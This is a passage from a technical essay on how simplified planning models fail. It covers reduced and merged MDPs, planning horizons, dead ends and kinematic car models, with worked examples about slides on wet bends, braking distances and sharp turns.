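Their method uses a "0/1 reduced model", in which each action keeps either one outcome (0, ignoring chance) or all of them (1, including chance fully). The 2018 paper introduced the idea to improve plans in general. Its example is a robot that can cross an open area on a crude plan but needs a better one for a narrow corridor. The 2019 paper uses the model to limit risky replanning.

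A person first lists the features that mark a risky state. The program then makes small sample problems by taking random walks of limited length through the real problem, and solves them with the full model. From the solutions it estimates $r(s)$, the probability of reaching a risky state from $s$. The reduced model for the real problem follows from a threshold:

$$\theta'(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{all outcomes of } a & \text{if } r(s)\ge 0.25\\ \text{the most likely outcome of } a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

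The result is still an ordinary MDP, so any standard solver can handle it. Lowering the threshold applies the full model to more of the problem, which makes risky replanning rarer but slows planning.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method on their sixteen charging, racing and sailing problems. They used thirty samples to estimate the probabilities and 100 simulated trials to measure the results. In the charging problems, an electric car on a university campus buys and sells electricity while its owner is at work. The owner may leave early, and a state is risky if the battery can no longer reach the required level in time. The racetrack is harder than the usual one, with a 0.1 chance that the car slips and a 0.2 chance that its acceleration is off by one unit. In the sailing problems, the boat goes where the sailor steers it, but the wind changes at random.

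They compared the 0/1 reduced model with a determinization that keeps only each action's most likely outcome and a model that keeps two outcomes per action. The table shows four of the sixteen problems. Extra cost is relative to the optimal policy. Time saved is relative to solving the full model and accounts for time spent replanning.

| Problem | Model | Risky replans | Extra cost | Time saved |
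|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging, first reward function | One outcome | 12.91 | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| | Two outcomes | 7.16 | 48.4% | 16.0% |
| | 0/1 | 0 | 7.0% | 21.5% |
| Racetrack-Ring-5 | One outcome | 26.20 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| | Two outcomes | 11.58 | 30.5% | 82.9% |
| | 0/1 | 17.00 | 17.2% | 94.4% |
| Sailing-40, goal in the middle | One outcome | 9.59 | 65.6% | 94.6% |
| | Two outcomes | 33.15 | 37.8% | 88.9% |
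| | 0/1 | 1.11 | 3.1% | 85.0% |
| Sailing-80, goal in the corner | One outcome | 50.3 | 39.2% | 87.0% |
| | Two outcomes | 16.7 | 13.3% | 70.3% |
| | 0/1 | 13.25 | 2.8% | 83.9% |

The 0/1 model led to fewer risky replans than the determinization on all sixteen problems, and to none in the charging problems. It also had a lower cost on every problem. On two problems it saved more planning time than the determinization, presumably because the agent replanned less often.

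The 0/1 model's lead over the two-outcome model is less consistent. It had fewer risky replans on thirteen problems, the same number on one and more on two. The larger of those two differences was on Racetrack-Ring-5, where the 0/1 model had 17.00 risky replans and the two-outcome model 11.58. The 0/1 plans still cost less on that problem, so lower cost does not always mean fewer risky replans. On Racetrack-Ring-6, the 0/1 model had 3.33 and the two-outcome model 3.28, too close to separate without error bars, and the two-outcome plans cost slightly less.

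Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write that negative side effects fall as the model becomes more faithful, but both size-40 sailing problems are exceptions. With the goal in the middle, adding a second outcome to the model raised the average number of risky replans from 9.59 to 33.15. Adding an outcome can change the boat's route as well as its preparations, and the new route may pass through places where the model's remaining gaps matter more. This explanation is a guess, since the published figures are only averages.

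The counts of risky replans for charging combine 25 problem instances. An eight-hour stay has only 16 half-hour steps, so the highest count, 19.90 for determinization with another reward function, is probably a total over all 25, or less than one risky replan per stay. On the racetrack, replanning while moving away from the goal counts as much as replanning after hitting a wall or a pothole. The experiment shows that the method adds detail in whatever states a person has marked as risky, but it doesn't measure how much harm this prevents.

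### Where the method can miss a danger

The program considers only the features that someone has listed. If nobody lists the cycle lane beside the pavement, the program won't look for ways of sliding into it, even with more samples. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave identifying risks automatically to future work, perhaps using a limited number of human demonstrations.

In a related 2022 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues, an agent learns a penalty for side effects after deployment, either from human corrections and demonstrations or from its own exploration. It accepts a limited loss on its main task to avoid those side effects. They restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, since an agent can learn about rugs by dirtying a few but should not learn about streets by making mistakes in them.

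The threshold doesn't account for severity. The agent uses the full model for a state with a 0.3 chance of leading to a shallow pothole, but not for one with a 0.2 chance of leading into the path of a lorry.

Whether the program includes a slide in its plan also depends on how far ahead it looks. At high speed, the pavement robot's chance of sliding on its next move is 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25. If it keeps moving at that speed and the slides are independent, its chance of at least one slide is 0.19 after two moves and $1-0.9^3=0.271$ after three. So a program that looks three moves ahead would include the slide, but one that looks one move ahead would leave it out, even in the example that motivates the method. At low speed, the probability doesn't reach 0.25 until the fifteenth move.

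The estimate $r(s)$ can also be too low if it is the chance of reaching the street under the sample's best policy, because the robot may not follow that policy. The sample includes slides, so suppose its best policy is to go slowly. The chance of a slide over ten moves is then 0.18, which is low enough for the program to use the reduced model on the pavement. That model omits slides, so the robot has no reason to go slowly, and its chance of ending up in the street rises to 0.65. The program could guard against this by estimating the risk of each action separately, or under the policy computed with the reduced model.

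Thirty samples may also be too few to detect rare events. If each random walk had a 2 percent chance of including a slide, then more than half the time, none of the thirty would include one.

### Planning while moving

An agent that can plan while it acts may not need to stop at all. Pineda and Zilberstein call this continual planning, and their agent with the exception counter relies on it. The difficulty is that the agent doesn't yet know where its current action will lead. Their algorithm therefore adds an artificial start state $\hat s$ to the reduced model, with a single free action $\hat a$ that leads to every possible result of the current action $a$:

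$$\Pr(\langle s',k\rangle\mid\hat s,\hat a)=T(s,a,s')$$

These probabilities come from the full model, so the new plan also covers the unlikely results. As before, $k$ is the number of exceptions the planner allows for.

With $k=1$, the pavement robot has an action ready when it slides, say a move back towards the kerb. While it makes that move, it plans both for reaching the pavement and for slipping back into the street. Nobody has had to tell it that streets are dangerous, because the plan allows for any single exception, whether harmful or not. With $k=0$, the algorithm computes a new plan during every move, and that plan covers the slide as well. But the robot then has an action for the street only if the new plan is ready by the time it arrives there, whereas with $k=1$ the action is already in the old plan. (In Pineda and Zilberstein's 2014 experiment, the car with $k=0$ had to brake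 to a halt before it could replan.)

The 0/1 model, by contrast, allows for any number of slides in the states that get the full model, but it ignores unlikely outcomes everywhere else. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's experiment did not include a model with one exception, so it doesn't show which approach would leave an agent stranded less often. That comparison would have been useful because the one-exception model did so well on Pineda and Zilberstein's racetrack and is the more serious rival.

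Continual planning avoids delay only if the new plan is ready when the current action ends. Suppose planning takes four seconds and the robot's move takes one. The robot then waits three seconds for its plan, safely on the pavement if the move succeeds but in the street if it slips back. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels ten metres during half a second of planning. If its current action lasts a tenth of a second, that action covers only the first two metres, and the car travels the other eight without a planned action.

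Pineda and Zilberstein also have a version for this case, which plans during every action. The agent can interrupt the planning at any time and take whichever action currently looks best, so it never has to stand still while it plans. But its estimates may be poor just after a surprise, so it risks moving the wrong way.

A plan can also be out of date by the time it is finished. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested language models on three games that carry on while the model reasons. As they cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the average score of an agent that planned before acting fell from 0.92 to 0.05. In Snake, it steered into a wall because it was following a plan made for a position the snake had already left. A second design ran a slow planner and a fast one in parallel, and the fast one could read the slow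 one's unfinished reasoning along with the latest game state. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

Schneider and colleagues found that this parallel design has limits. They tested it in versions of Snake and Frogger that allowed far fewer tokens per step. On the kinds of task it had trained on, its reward was 60 percent lower at the fastest setting than at the slowest. The reward of their own agent, which had trained under time pressure, fell by 18 percent. They also tried giving an agent new observations while it was still reasoning. This raised its reward in Snake from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per step, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at 50 tokens. Language models in arcade games differ greatly from MDP solvers in cars, but both gain little from new information when they have no time to act on it.

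An agent sometimes has to commit to an action before it has a complete plan. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan et al., 2023) describes a traveller who must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. The train leaves in six minutes, but planning the rest of the train journey takes eight. A traveller who needs a complete plan before leaving can only take a taxi, which succeeds with probability 0.25. The traveller could instead spend four minutes on the taxi plan and, if it doesn't work out, board the train and finish planning on the way, which succeeds with probability $0.25+0.75\times0.8=0.85$.

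An agent that acts before it has finished planning can lose other options. A traveller who boards the train can no longer take the taxi, and will be late if the train stops at the wrong terminal. Elboher and colleagues show that finding the best moment to commit is intractable in general, even without chance events. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) presents a working planner that acts while it plans, and also warns that an agent cannot take back an action once it has started. This is a reason for an agent to prepare its first few moves before it enters an intersection.

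Designers of self-driving cars do prepare such moves. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews planners that work out several branches in advance. At an intersection, the car might have one branch for going ahead if another vehicle yields and one for stopping if it turns across the car's path. Both branches start with the same stretch, which the car follows until it is clear what the other vehicle is doing. As with the 0/1 model, this covers only events that somebody foresaw.

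A controller that misses its deadline can also follow the rest of its previous plan, which is one of three options in *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025). This is reasonable when the car is still near its planned position, but it won't be after an outcome that the simplified model left out.

### Dead ends

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which even the best policy has no chance of reaching the goal, so even instant replanning is useless there. Delay can turn a risky state into a dead end. A robot in the street is not in a dead end as long as it can still get back to the pavement, but it may soon be in one if it stops to think and a lorry arrives. If sliding leads only to a dead end, the agent has to act before it slides. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (2019) studies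 planners that try to keep a backup route to a safe state at all times, though here too a person has to specify which states are safe.

Dead ends also make the ordinary stochastic shortest path formulation unreliable. If every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, every policy may have an infinite expected cost, and the planner cannot use expected cost to choose between them. Kolobov and colleagues offer two solutions. In the one for problems where failure is unacceptable, such as climbing Mount Everest, the planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal and then picks the lowest-cost policy among those that achieve this maximum.

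If failure does have a price $D$, it seems natural to charge $D$ on entering a dead end, but this has an odd consequence. Take a state whose only action costs $\epsilon(D+1)$ and leads to the goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise to a dead end. Its expected cost is

$$\epsilon(D+1)+(1-\epsilon)D=D+\epsilon,$$

so a state with some hope counts as worse than one with none, however large $D$ is. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay $D$ and give up in any state where going on would cost at least that much. Pineda and Zilberstein use this cap in their flat-tyre problems. It keeps the costs finite, but a planner with a cap of 500 gives the same value to a wrecked car and to one that is certain to get home at a cost of 600.

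## What goes wrong when states are merged or the future is cut short?

A planner can keep every outcome of every action and still shrink its model by treating several states as one. This is called state abstraction, and sometimes it makes the plan no worse. Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the example of an agent that wants to reach the far end of a wide, empty hallway. The agent needs to track its position along the hall but not its distance from the walls. If the hall is a grid of 100 rows and 20 columns, merging each row into one state reduces 2,000 states to 100, and the agent reaches the exit just as fast.

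Formally, an abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each detailed state $s$ to a group $\phi(s)$. Every state also has a weight $w(s)$, and the weights within a group sum to one. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, build the merged model by averaging over each group's members. They work with rewards. In terms of costs, for groups $x$ and $x'$, the definitions are

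$$C_\phi(x,a)=\sum_{s\in x}w(s)\,C(s,a),\qquad T_\phi(x,a,x')=\sum_{s\in x}w(s)\sum_{s'\in x'}T(s,a,s')$$

Merging states into groups produces an ordinary MDP with fewer states. Its solution gives one action per group, and the agent takes that action in every state of the group.

### Wet bends and dry bends

Suppose a car's planner merges wet bends with dry ones, and 5 percent of bends are wet. A slide costs 100. Going fast costs 1 and leads to a slide with probability 0.01 on a dry bend and 0.5 on a wet one. Going slowly costs 5, with a slide probability of 0 on a dry bend and 0.02 on a wet one. If the weights match how often each kind of bend occurs, the expected costs are:

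| | Dry bend | Wet bend | Merged bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 51 | $0.95\times2+0.05\times51=4.45$ |
| Slow | 5 | 7 | $0.95\times5+0.05\times7=5.10$ |

Going fast has a lower penalty than going slowly in the merged model, so the car goes fast everywhere. This is the right choice on dry bends, but on wet bends it incurs a penalty of 51, compared with 7 for going slowly.

Even a working rain sensor would make no difference, because the policy has only one entry for "bend" and so can't respond differently to wet and dry bends. The best policy that treats all bends alike incurs an average penalty of 4.45 per bend, while one that slowed down only in the wet would average 2.25.

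Unlike a determinization, the merged model includes slides. It gives a fast car a 3.45 percent chance of sliding, which is the correct average over all bends. Comparing the model's predictions with the car's total costs over a year would therefore reveal no error. Only sorting the slides by weather would show that 72 percent of them happened on the 5 percent of bends that were wet.

The merged model's plan also depends on the weight given to wet bends. The car goes slowly only if that weight is above about 6.4 percent. If the designers set the weight from a whole year's driving and it falls below that threshold, the car will still go fast in a month when 30 percent of bends are wet. Its average penalty that month will be 16.7, compared with 5.6 for going slowly everywhere.

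### When is merging harmless?

If the car faced a single bend and then stopped, merging wet and dry bends would be harmless whenever both had the same best action. In a longer problem, having the same best action is not enough, because the planner also uses a state's value to decide whether to go there.

A planner that merges two states because they share a best action can still act correctly in those states but choose the wrong route to them. Suppose two roads leave a junction. The left one takes 3 minutes to reach a bend that is 10 minutes from home, and the right one takes 2 minutes to reach a bend that is 30 minutes from home. A planner might merge the bends because braking is the best action at both. If it weights them equally, it estimates 20 more minutes from either bend, so it takes the right road, with a predicted total of 22 minutes instead of 23. The right road actually takes 32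 minutes, and the left road takes 13.

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the conditions for merging states into five kinds, which they restate in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The conditions run from strictest to loosest, and two states that meet one condition also meet every looser one.

| What merged states must have in common | Is the merged model's best policy optimal in the full model? |
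|---|---|
| The immediate cost of each action and its chance of leading to each group | Yes |
| The expected cost of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The expected cost of each action when the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its expected cost | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

A small test problem shows how much the looser conditions reduce the number of states. An agent moves around a grid and also has a counter and a colour, each with $d$ possible values. It can advance either of them, but doing so never helps. The penalty for advancing the counter is always the same, so the counter affects no action's value. The third condition therefore lets the planner ignore the counter, which reduces the number of states from the order of $d^2$ to the order of $d$. The penalty for advancing the colour depends on the current colour, so the planner can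 ignore colour only under the fourth condition. The number of states then no longer depends on $d$. Under the fifth condition the planner also ignores the agent's vertical position, and its policy is no longer optimal.

Checking the third or fourth condition usually means solving the full problem, which the simplification was meant to avoid. Walsh and colleagues therefore solve some sample problems and, in new problems of the same type, keep only the variables that mattered in at least one sample problem. They warn that this can fail if the sample is small or the new problem is unusual. For example, if every sampled drive is dry, the planner will leave out wetness as irrelevant.

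### How much can approximate merging cost?

Two states are rarely identical in any of these respects. Abel and colleagues ask what happens when the planner merges states that are merely similar. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size, where $\gamma<1$. If the optimal values of every action differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between any two states in a group, the policy from the merged model loses at most this much, whatever state the agent starts in:

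$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V$ is expected reward, so higher is better. The proof has three steps. Averaging introduces an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each future step, so the merged model's action values are off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The planner may then overrate a bad action and underrate the best one by this much each, which makes its choice up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse. Since the agent can make such a mistake at every step, summing the losses multiplies the bound by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

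Unlike the merged model's own average, the bound covers every state, including the rare ones, but it is loose. With $\gamma=0.95$, the value in their experiments, it comes to $800\varepsilon$. No policy can collect more than 20 in total, so when $\varepsilon$ is 0.025 or more, the bound holds for every policy and is therefore useless. It also gives no guarantee for a drive in which future costs count in full, because the right-hand side grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

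Their second bound requires that rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between merged states. A planner can check this without solving the problem, but the guarantee is much weaker. For a problem with 100 states and the same $\gamma$, the bound is about 1.5 million times $\varepsilon$, so the differences would have to be smaller than about 0.000013 for the bound to rule out even the largest possible loss.

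Real losses can be far smaller than these. In the experiments, merging some states in a chain of ten cost nothing at all, and in a small minefield it cost very little. A taxi problem with 626 states behaved differently. The taxi's performance held up until $\varepsilon$ was between 0.02 and 0.025 and then collapsed. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the taxi having a goal. Once merging removes a distinction that it needs to deliver its passengers, it earns nothing. In a randomly generated problem with many nearly optimal policies, the value declined smoothly instead. A drive to a destination is more like the taxi problem, which is a reason to distrust a merged model that has "only" become slightly coarser since the last test. (These experiments began by solving each problem exactly, so they don't show how much time merging would save.)

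*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the value an agent can lose per episode by merging states and shows that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, so a sharper analysis may not help much in general. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead looks for more ways to merge states without any loss, using a condition based on a linear relationship between the value functions of the full and merged processes. But finding the smallest model that meets a given standard of similarity is NP-hard, a result that *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* credits to Even-Dar and Mansour.

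### Keeping the distinctions that matter

In the bend example, the value of going fast differs by 49 between wet and dry bends, so a planner that compared action values would never merge them. The difficulty is finding such distinctions with little computation. In 1994, Dearden and Boutilier were working on abstraction for planning under time limits. They removed details with a negligible effect, bounded the resulting loss, and restored details when there was time to improve the plan.

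In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) merge states based on a property the designer cares about, such as never running out of battery. Their example, an electric taxi on a grid, has 93 states on a 3 × 3 map and about ten million on a 100 × 100 map. Their program works out which facts about a state are enough to make it good or bad with respect to the property, and merges states that are good or bad for the same reasons. These facts can be as specific as "the battery is at level 2 or above", so the merged model can keep the one threshold that matters and drop other distinctions between battery levels.

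One way to describe a group of merged states is by the weighted average of its members. Another is to give each transition probability as an interval that covers all the members. A third is to treat the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses which member of the group the agent is really in. The game did best in experiments comparing the three.

The interval version would have helped at the bend. It gives a slide probability of 0.01 to 0.5 for a fast car and 0 to 0.02 for a slow one, so the expected cost is 2 to 51 for going fast and 5 to 7 for going slowly. The wide range for going fast signals that the group contains very different states, which the average of 4.45 hides. A planner that guards against the worst case goes slowly everywhere. This raises its average cost from 4.45 to 5.10, but the car slides on 0.1 percent of bends instead of 3.45 percent.

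The method still begins by analysing the whole detailed model, so it doesn't save an agent any time on a new problem. Schmidt and colleagues present it as a step towards a practical method. They found that the reasons identified in small problems often carry over to larger ones, so a designer could do the slow analysis in advance on a small map.

An abstraction can also keep detail in some regions and drop it in others. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a class of abstractions that ranges from very coarse groups to the full model. Take a road with 90 straight positions and 10 bends. Recording whether the road is wet at every position gives 200 states, and recording it only at the bends gives 110. The smaller model is enough if the car can choose its speed at the bend. If the car has to start braking on the straight, the model must record wetness there too.

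The agent can also keep the same groups but use the merged solution differently. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, compare a naive and a smart way of converting a merged policy into one for the detailed states. The smart way has a strictly better guarantee and did better in experiments. They explain the difference partly by the action gap, which is the difference in true expected cost between the best action and another action in the same state. At the bend, the car could use the full model, which includes the actual wetness, to look one step ahead, and use the merged model only for what comes afterwards. It would then compare 51 with 7 and slow down. This corrects only the current choice, so it doesn't help if the car should have taken a different road earlier to avoid wet bends.

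### A horizon shorter than the braking distance

A planner can also leave out states because they are too far away. SSIPP, a planner that Pineda and Zilberstein mention, removes every state beyond a certain distance. Car controllers more often use a fixed horizon, measured in seconds. A short horizon can save a lot of computing time, as it did for the driving planner MPCFormer. It can even improve decisions when the model is poor, because errors grow as predictions get longer. But a collision may come within the horizon only when it is too late to avoid.

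Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2b)=25^2/(2\times5)=62.5$ metres. With a two-second horizon, a prediction at constant speed reaches only 50 metres ahead. When a stationary obstacle first appears in the prediction, the car is already 12.5 metres past the last point at which it could have stopped. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from that moment, it hits the obstacle at

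$$\sqrt{25^2-2\times5\times50}\approx 11\text{ metres per second.}$$

That figure is optimistic, because a planner with this horizon can avoid a collision within its plan without braking hard. If the car brakes gently at 1 m/s², it covers 48 metres in two seconds, so the plan ends 2 metres short of the obstacle and counts as collision-free. The car is still moving at 23 metres per second at that point, but the crash happens after the plan ends. If the planner keeps replanning and always brakes just hard enough to avoid a collision in the next two seconds, the car reaches full braking after about half a second and hits the obstacle at about 13.5 metres per second.

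The same planner works at lower speeds. A prediction at constant speed shows the obstacle in time to stop if the horizon is at least $v/(2b)$, so a two-second horizon is enough up to 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The designers could test the car in town for months without seeing the fault. At 30 metres per second, the car would hit the obstacle at 17 metres per second even with full braking. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², two seconds is enough only up to 10 metres per second.

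Discounting shortens the future more gradually. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the effective horizon is on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a factor of 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second gives a horizon of about two seconds. A crash ten seconds away with a penalty of 100 then counts for about 0.6, which is less than the penalty for braking in many models.

### Pricing the end of the plan

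A longer horizon is the obvious repair, but the usual one is a terminal cost, an estimate of everything that happens after the plan ends. For a horizon of $H$ steps, the planner looks for the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}C(s_t,a_t)+\hat V(s_H)\right]$$

If $\hat V$ equals the true optimal cost $V^*$, this is the Bellman equation applied $H$ times, and even a one-step plan picks the best action. A planner without a terminal cost in effect sets $\hat V$ to zero and treats the end of the horizon as the end of the trip. If $\hat V$ is off by at most $\delta$ in every state, the chosen plan costs at most $2\delta$ more than the best one, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards.

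A crude terminal cost is enough for the braking car. The planner adds the cost of a crash to any plan that ends with less road ahead than the car needs to stop. If the car is 100 metres from the obstacle, driving on for two seconds would leave it 50 metres away when it needs 62.5 metres to stop, so the planner now rates this plan worse than one that brakes in time. However, like the penalty for sliding off the road, this cost still lets the car trade safety for time.

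A safe terminal set removes that choice. It is a set of states in which every plan must end, and from each of them the agent must have a safe action that keeps it in the set. If the car starts with such a plan and the model is right, it will have a safe plan at every later step, because after each action the rest of the plan is still valid and the planner can extend it by one safe action inside the set.

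In the example, the set contains the states in which the stopping distance $v^2/(2b)$ is no greater than the clear road ahead. Braking keeps the car in the set because the stopping distance shrinks by at least a metre for every metre travelled. If the car can't see beyond 50 metres, it has to treat the edge of its view as an obstacle, which lowers its speed by about a tenth, to 22.4 metres per second, so that it can stop in time.

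A set of allowed end states that is too small can leave the car without a plan. If every two-second plan had to end at a standstill, the car could drive at no more than 10 metres per second, because it can't stop from a higher speed in that time. At 25 metres per second, the planner would find no valid plan, even on an empty road.

Which states the planner classes as safe also depends on the braking rate its model assumes. On a wet road with half the grip, a car that starts to brake 62.5 metres from the obstacle, which the planner classes as safe, hits it at 17.7 metres per second. Merging wet and dry roads into one state barely helps. If 5 percent of roads are wet, the average braking rate is 4.875 m/s², so the planner lets the car wait until it is 64.1 metres away, although it needs 125 metres to stop on a wet road.

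## Why can a simplified vehicle model fail in a sharp turn?

The simplest common model of a car leaves out grip, which carries a similar risk to assuming the wrong braking rate. Many planners use this model because it has few parameters and works well at low speed, but in a sharp turn taken too fast, it predicts a path that the car can't follow.

### Planning by repeated optimisation

Self-driving cars often steer by model predictive control, the method that the one-fifth-scale truck in *AlphaTruck* used. The state $s_t$ contains the car's position, heading and speed, and the action $a_t$ is a steering angle and an acceleration. A function $f$ predicts the next state. From the current state $s_0$, the planner solves

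$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}C(s_t,a_t)+\hat V(s_H)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

together with limits on steering, acceleration and position. This is planning in an MDP whose states and actions are continuous, so the planner can't go through them one by one as value iteration does. The dynamics are usually deterministic, so the planner needs only one sequence of actions from the current state, and not a policy that covers every state.

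The car carries out the first action, measures its new state and solves the problem again. Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, ran this loop ten times a second on a real car, with an eight-step plan that looked 1.6 seconds ahead. Like FF-Replan, the method plans as if nothing were uncertain, but it replans on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Frequent replanning corrects small errors. If the car ends up five centimetres wide of its path, the next plan starts from there. But each new plan uses the same model, so it repeats any error in the model.

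### Two models of a car

Both models in common use are bicycle models, with one front and one rear wheel. In the kinematic model, the car goes where its wheels point. Let $x$ and $y$ be the position of its centre of mass, $\psi$ its heading, $v$ its speed, $a$ its acceleration and $\delta$ the steering angle of the front wheel. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$. The equations are

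$$\dot x=v\cos(\psi+\beta),\quad \dot y=v\sin(\psi+\beta),\quad \dot\psi=\frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta,\quad \dot v=a$$

$$\beta=\arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right)$$

where a dot means the rate of change and $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of mass moves. An engineer can find the two parameters, $l_f$ and $l_r$, with a tape measure and a set of scales.

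The dynamic model adds mass, rotation and tyre forces. For small steering angles, its main equations are

$$m(\dot v_y+v_x\dot\psi)=F_f+F_r,\qquad I_z\ddot\psi=l_fF_f-l_rF_r$$

Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, $m$ is the mass, and $I_z$ is the car's resistance to being turned. $F_f$ and $F_r$ are the sideways forces at the front and rear tyres. A tyre produces this force only when it slips, meaning that it moves at a slight angle, called the slip angle, to the direction it points in.

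The dynamic model breaks down near a standstill because its formula for the slip angle divides by the car's speed. The kinematic model works well at those speeds, so the racing controller in *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) uses a kinematic model up to 8 metres per second and blends into a dynamic one above that.

### The same curve at any speed

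In the kinematic model, the radius of the turn is the car's speed divided by its rate of rotation:

$$R=\frac{v}{\dot\psi}=\frac{l_r}{\sin\beta}$$

Speed cancels out of the model's steering calculation. For Kong and colleagues' car, a Hyundai Azera with $l_f=1.105$ metres and $l_r=1.738$ metres, the model gives a steering angle of about 8.1 degrees for a turn with a radius of 20 metres, whether the car is travelling at 5 metres per second or 50.

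A real car needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$ to stay on the curve. The road can provide at most about $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². If the road is wet and $\mu$ is 0.5, the car can hold the turn only up to

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu gR}=\sqrt{0.5\times9.81\times20}\approx9.9\text{ metres per second,}$$

or about 36 km/h.

Suppose the car enters the turn at 15 metres per second. It needs a sideways acceleration of 11.25 m/s² to follow the curve, but its tyres can supply only 4.9 m/s². The tightest circle it can follow at that speed has a radius of 46 metres. After one second, the kinematic model puts the car on the curve, but if the real car has kept its speed, it is at least 2.9 metres outside it, which is most of a lane's width.

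A planner that minimises travel time will choose the higher speed. A quarter circle of this turn is 31.4 metres long, which takes 2.1 seconds at 15 metres per second and 4.5 seconds at 7. In the kinematic model, slowing down adds travel time and has no benefit, as at the bend where the planner had discarded the slide as a possible outcome. But that slide had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, while a car taking this turn at 15 metres per second is certain to leave the curve. Keeping more outcomes per action wouldn't help, because the error is in how the model calculates the car's motion.

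Replanning doesn't fix this either. A tenth of a second later, the car is outside the curve, and the planner steers harder because more steering always tightens the turn in its model. The real front tyres are already at their limit, so the extra steering adds no sideways force. Slowing down would let the car turn more tightly, but speed has no effect on the turning radius in the kinematic model.

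Some planners simplify further and treat the car as a box that always points along the road, with accelerations that the planner chooses directly. Eilbrecht and Stursberg, in *Challenges of Trajectory Planning with Integrator Models on Curved Roads*, tested this on a simulated track with a limit of 3 m/s² on acceleration in each direction. A naive version of the planner applied the limit only to the accelerations it chose and left out the acceleration needed to follow the bend, so the car's actual accelerations exceeded the limit even though the chosen ones did not. At 100 km/h on a curve with a radius of 500 metres, the bend alone requires 1.5 m/s², half the limit.

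In a second test, Eilbrecht and Stursberg lowered the speed limit to 70 km/h around the tightest part of the track to make the task easier for the naive planner. It still broke the acceleration limit in places, though they note that the violations were fairly small. Their own version keeps the simple equations but precomputes tighter, speed-dependent limits for each stretch of road. It respected the acceleration limits and slowed the car less overall.

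### How far can the kinematic model be trusted?

A common rule is to trust the kinematic model only while the car's sideways acceleration is below half of what friction allows:

$$\frac{v^2}{R}<0.5\,\mu g$$

*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) credits the rule to a 2017 paper by Polack, Altché, d'Andréa-Novel and de La Fortelle. The same four researchers explain its origin in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018). They simulated a car in much more detail than the kinematic model does, including the load on each wheel, and drove it round curves of constant radius. For each curve and speed, they compared the steering angle this car needed with the kinematic model's angle, which is the same at every speed. They concluded that the model was valid below the limit.

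In the example turn, the rule allows $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5\times9.81\times20}\approx7.0$ metres per second, well below the limit of 9.9, provided that the planner uses the correct friction value. If it uses $\mu=1$, for a dry road, when $\mu$ is really 0.5, the rule allows 9.9 metres per second. At that speed the car is already at the limit of its grip, with none left for braking or avoiding an obstacle.

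Polack and colleagues build the rule into a planner that looks three seconds ahead and updates its path ten times a second. The planner aims for a speed within the limit and restricts the steering angle to match that speed. A second program steers the car along the path 100 times a second. It usually doesn't check for obstacles, because it is designed to follow a path that is already safe. If the planner produces a path the car can't follow, the second program can't find a safe alternative.

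The planner treats both the steering limit and obstacles as soft constraints, which it can violate for a penalty, and gives both a weight of 100. It may therefore plan to turn more sharply than the limit allows to avoid an obstacle. A human driver might do the same, but the kinematic model is no longer reliable beyond the limit, so the real vehicle may hit the obstacle even though the planned path avoids it.

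Tests on a real car suggest that the model's error grows gradually, with no sharp boundary at the limit. Kong and colleagues drove their Hyundai around a winding track at an average of 13.8 metres per second and compared its measured positions with the predictions of the kinematic and dynamic models. Both models, calculated in steps of 0.1 seconds, did about equally well for the first 0.4 seconds. After 0.8 seconds, the kinematic model was off by an average of 0.40 metres and the dynamic model by 0.27 metres.

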